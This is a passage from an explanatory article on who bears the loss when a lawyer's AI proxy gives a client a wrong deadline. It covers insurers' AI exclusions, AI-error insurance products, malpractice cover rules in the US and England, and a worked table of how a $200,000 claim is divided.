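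The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which includes malpractice cover. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, including promises made by a chatbot, so it would apply to both the engagement letter and the wrong deadline. The lawyer could argue that the real mistake was human, such as failing to remove an old memo, but an exclusion this broad would probably still apply because the proxy passed the mistake on.

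A form like this has no effect until an insurer adds it to a particular policy. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, but AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. To find out whether she is covered, a lawyer therefore has to read the additions to her own policy at each renewal and ask the insurer in writing about a proxy that answers clients by itself.

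Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began arranging insurance for AI agents. These products are mainly for businesses that build or deploy AI, and some pay only when a system performs worse than promised. Armilla's might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. That wouldn't help a lawyer whose proxy was as accurate as expected overall but gave one client the wrong date. Doctronic's malpractice policy is closer to what injured clients need, because it is meant to cover the AI's individual mistakes.

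Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, though Oregon and Idaho do. In Illinois, about four in ten solo lawyers reported in 2016 that they had none. England's solicitors' regulator requires firms to have at least £2 million of cover for each claim, or £3 million for most limited companies and limited liability partnerships. It also lists the exclusions that insurers may apply to this compulsory cover, and AI isn't among them. An English client is therefore much less likely to go unpaid because of an AI exclusion.

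### The lost claim in dollars

Suppose the man sues the lawyer and proves that he was her client, that the advice was negligent, and that he would have won $200,000 from his employer. The lawyer pays the supplier $300 a month, so its liability to her is capped at $3,600. Her malpractice policy has a $10,000 deductible and a limit well above the loss. For simplicity, suppose also that the supplier pays the full $3,600 without dispute and that nobody has legal costs.

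If the policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer pays the man $190,000 and the lawyer pays him $10,000. She then gets $3,600 from the supplier, which leaves her $6,400 out of pocket. If the policy excludes AI, she has to pay him the whole $200,000 and still gets only $3,600 back.

The table shows how much of the $200,000 each of them finally bears, including when she can't pay in full.

| Situation | Lawyer | Her insurer | Supplier | The man |
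|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $6,400 | $190,000 | $3,600 | $0 |
| No AI exclusion, but the jury finds the man 25% at fault | $6,400 | $140,000 | $3,600 | $50,000 |
| AI exclusion, and the lawyer can pay | $196,400 | $0 | $3,600 | $0 |
| AI exclusion, and the lawyer has only $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $3,600 | $156,400 |
| AI exclusion, and the lawyer has nothing | $0 | $0 | $3,600 | $196,400 |

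The supplier pays at most $3,600, even if its software caused the mistake, and the model developer pays nothing. In the last two rows, the supplier's money can reach the man only through the lawyer, and her other creditors may want a share. The supplier might also avoid paying anything by arguing that her payment to a client is an indirect loss, which its contract excludes.

The insurer, rather than the lawyer, might claim the $3,600, since an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's rights against others. She would then bear the full $10,000 deductible. If she couldn't pay it, how much the man received would depend on the policy. Some insurers pay the whole claim and collect the deductible from the lawyer afterwards, while others pay only the amount above the deductible.

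Legal costs make every outcome in the table worse. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyer, and many claimants agree to pay theirs a third of what they recover, so the man would keep about $133,000 of a full $200,000 award. An AI exclusion would also usually remove the insurer's duty to defend the lawyer he is suing. She might then spend tens of thousands of dollars on her defence before a court decided whether she owed him anything, which would leave less money for him if he won.

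The supplier would pay much more if its conduct had been bad enough to lift the cap. Suppose 40 other lawyers had reported the same wrong deadline and the supplier had ignored them for months. If a court found this grossly negligent, the lawyer could try to recover most of what she had paid the man. She would need the supplier's records of those complaints, and enough money to sue to obtain them.

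If the lawyer went bankrupt, the court would probably cancel what she still owed the client, because bankruptcy usually wipes out debts for negligence. Most American states have a fund that compensates clients whose lawyers steal from them, but they don't cover losses from negligent advice.
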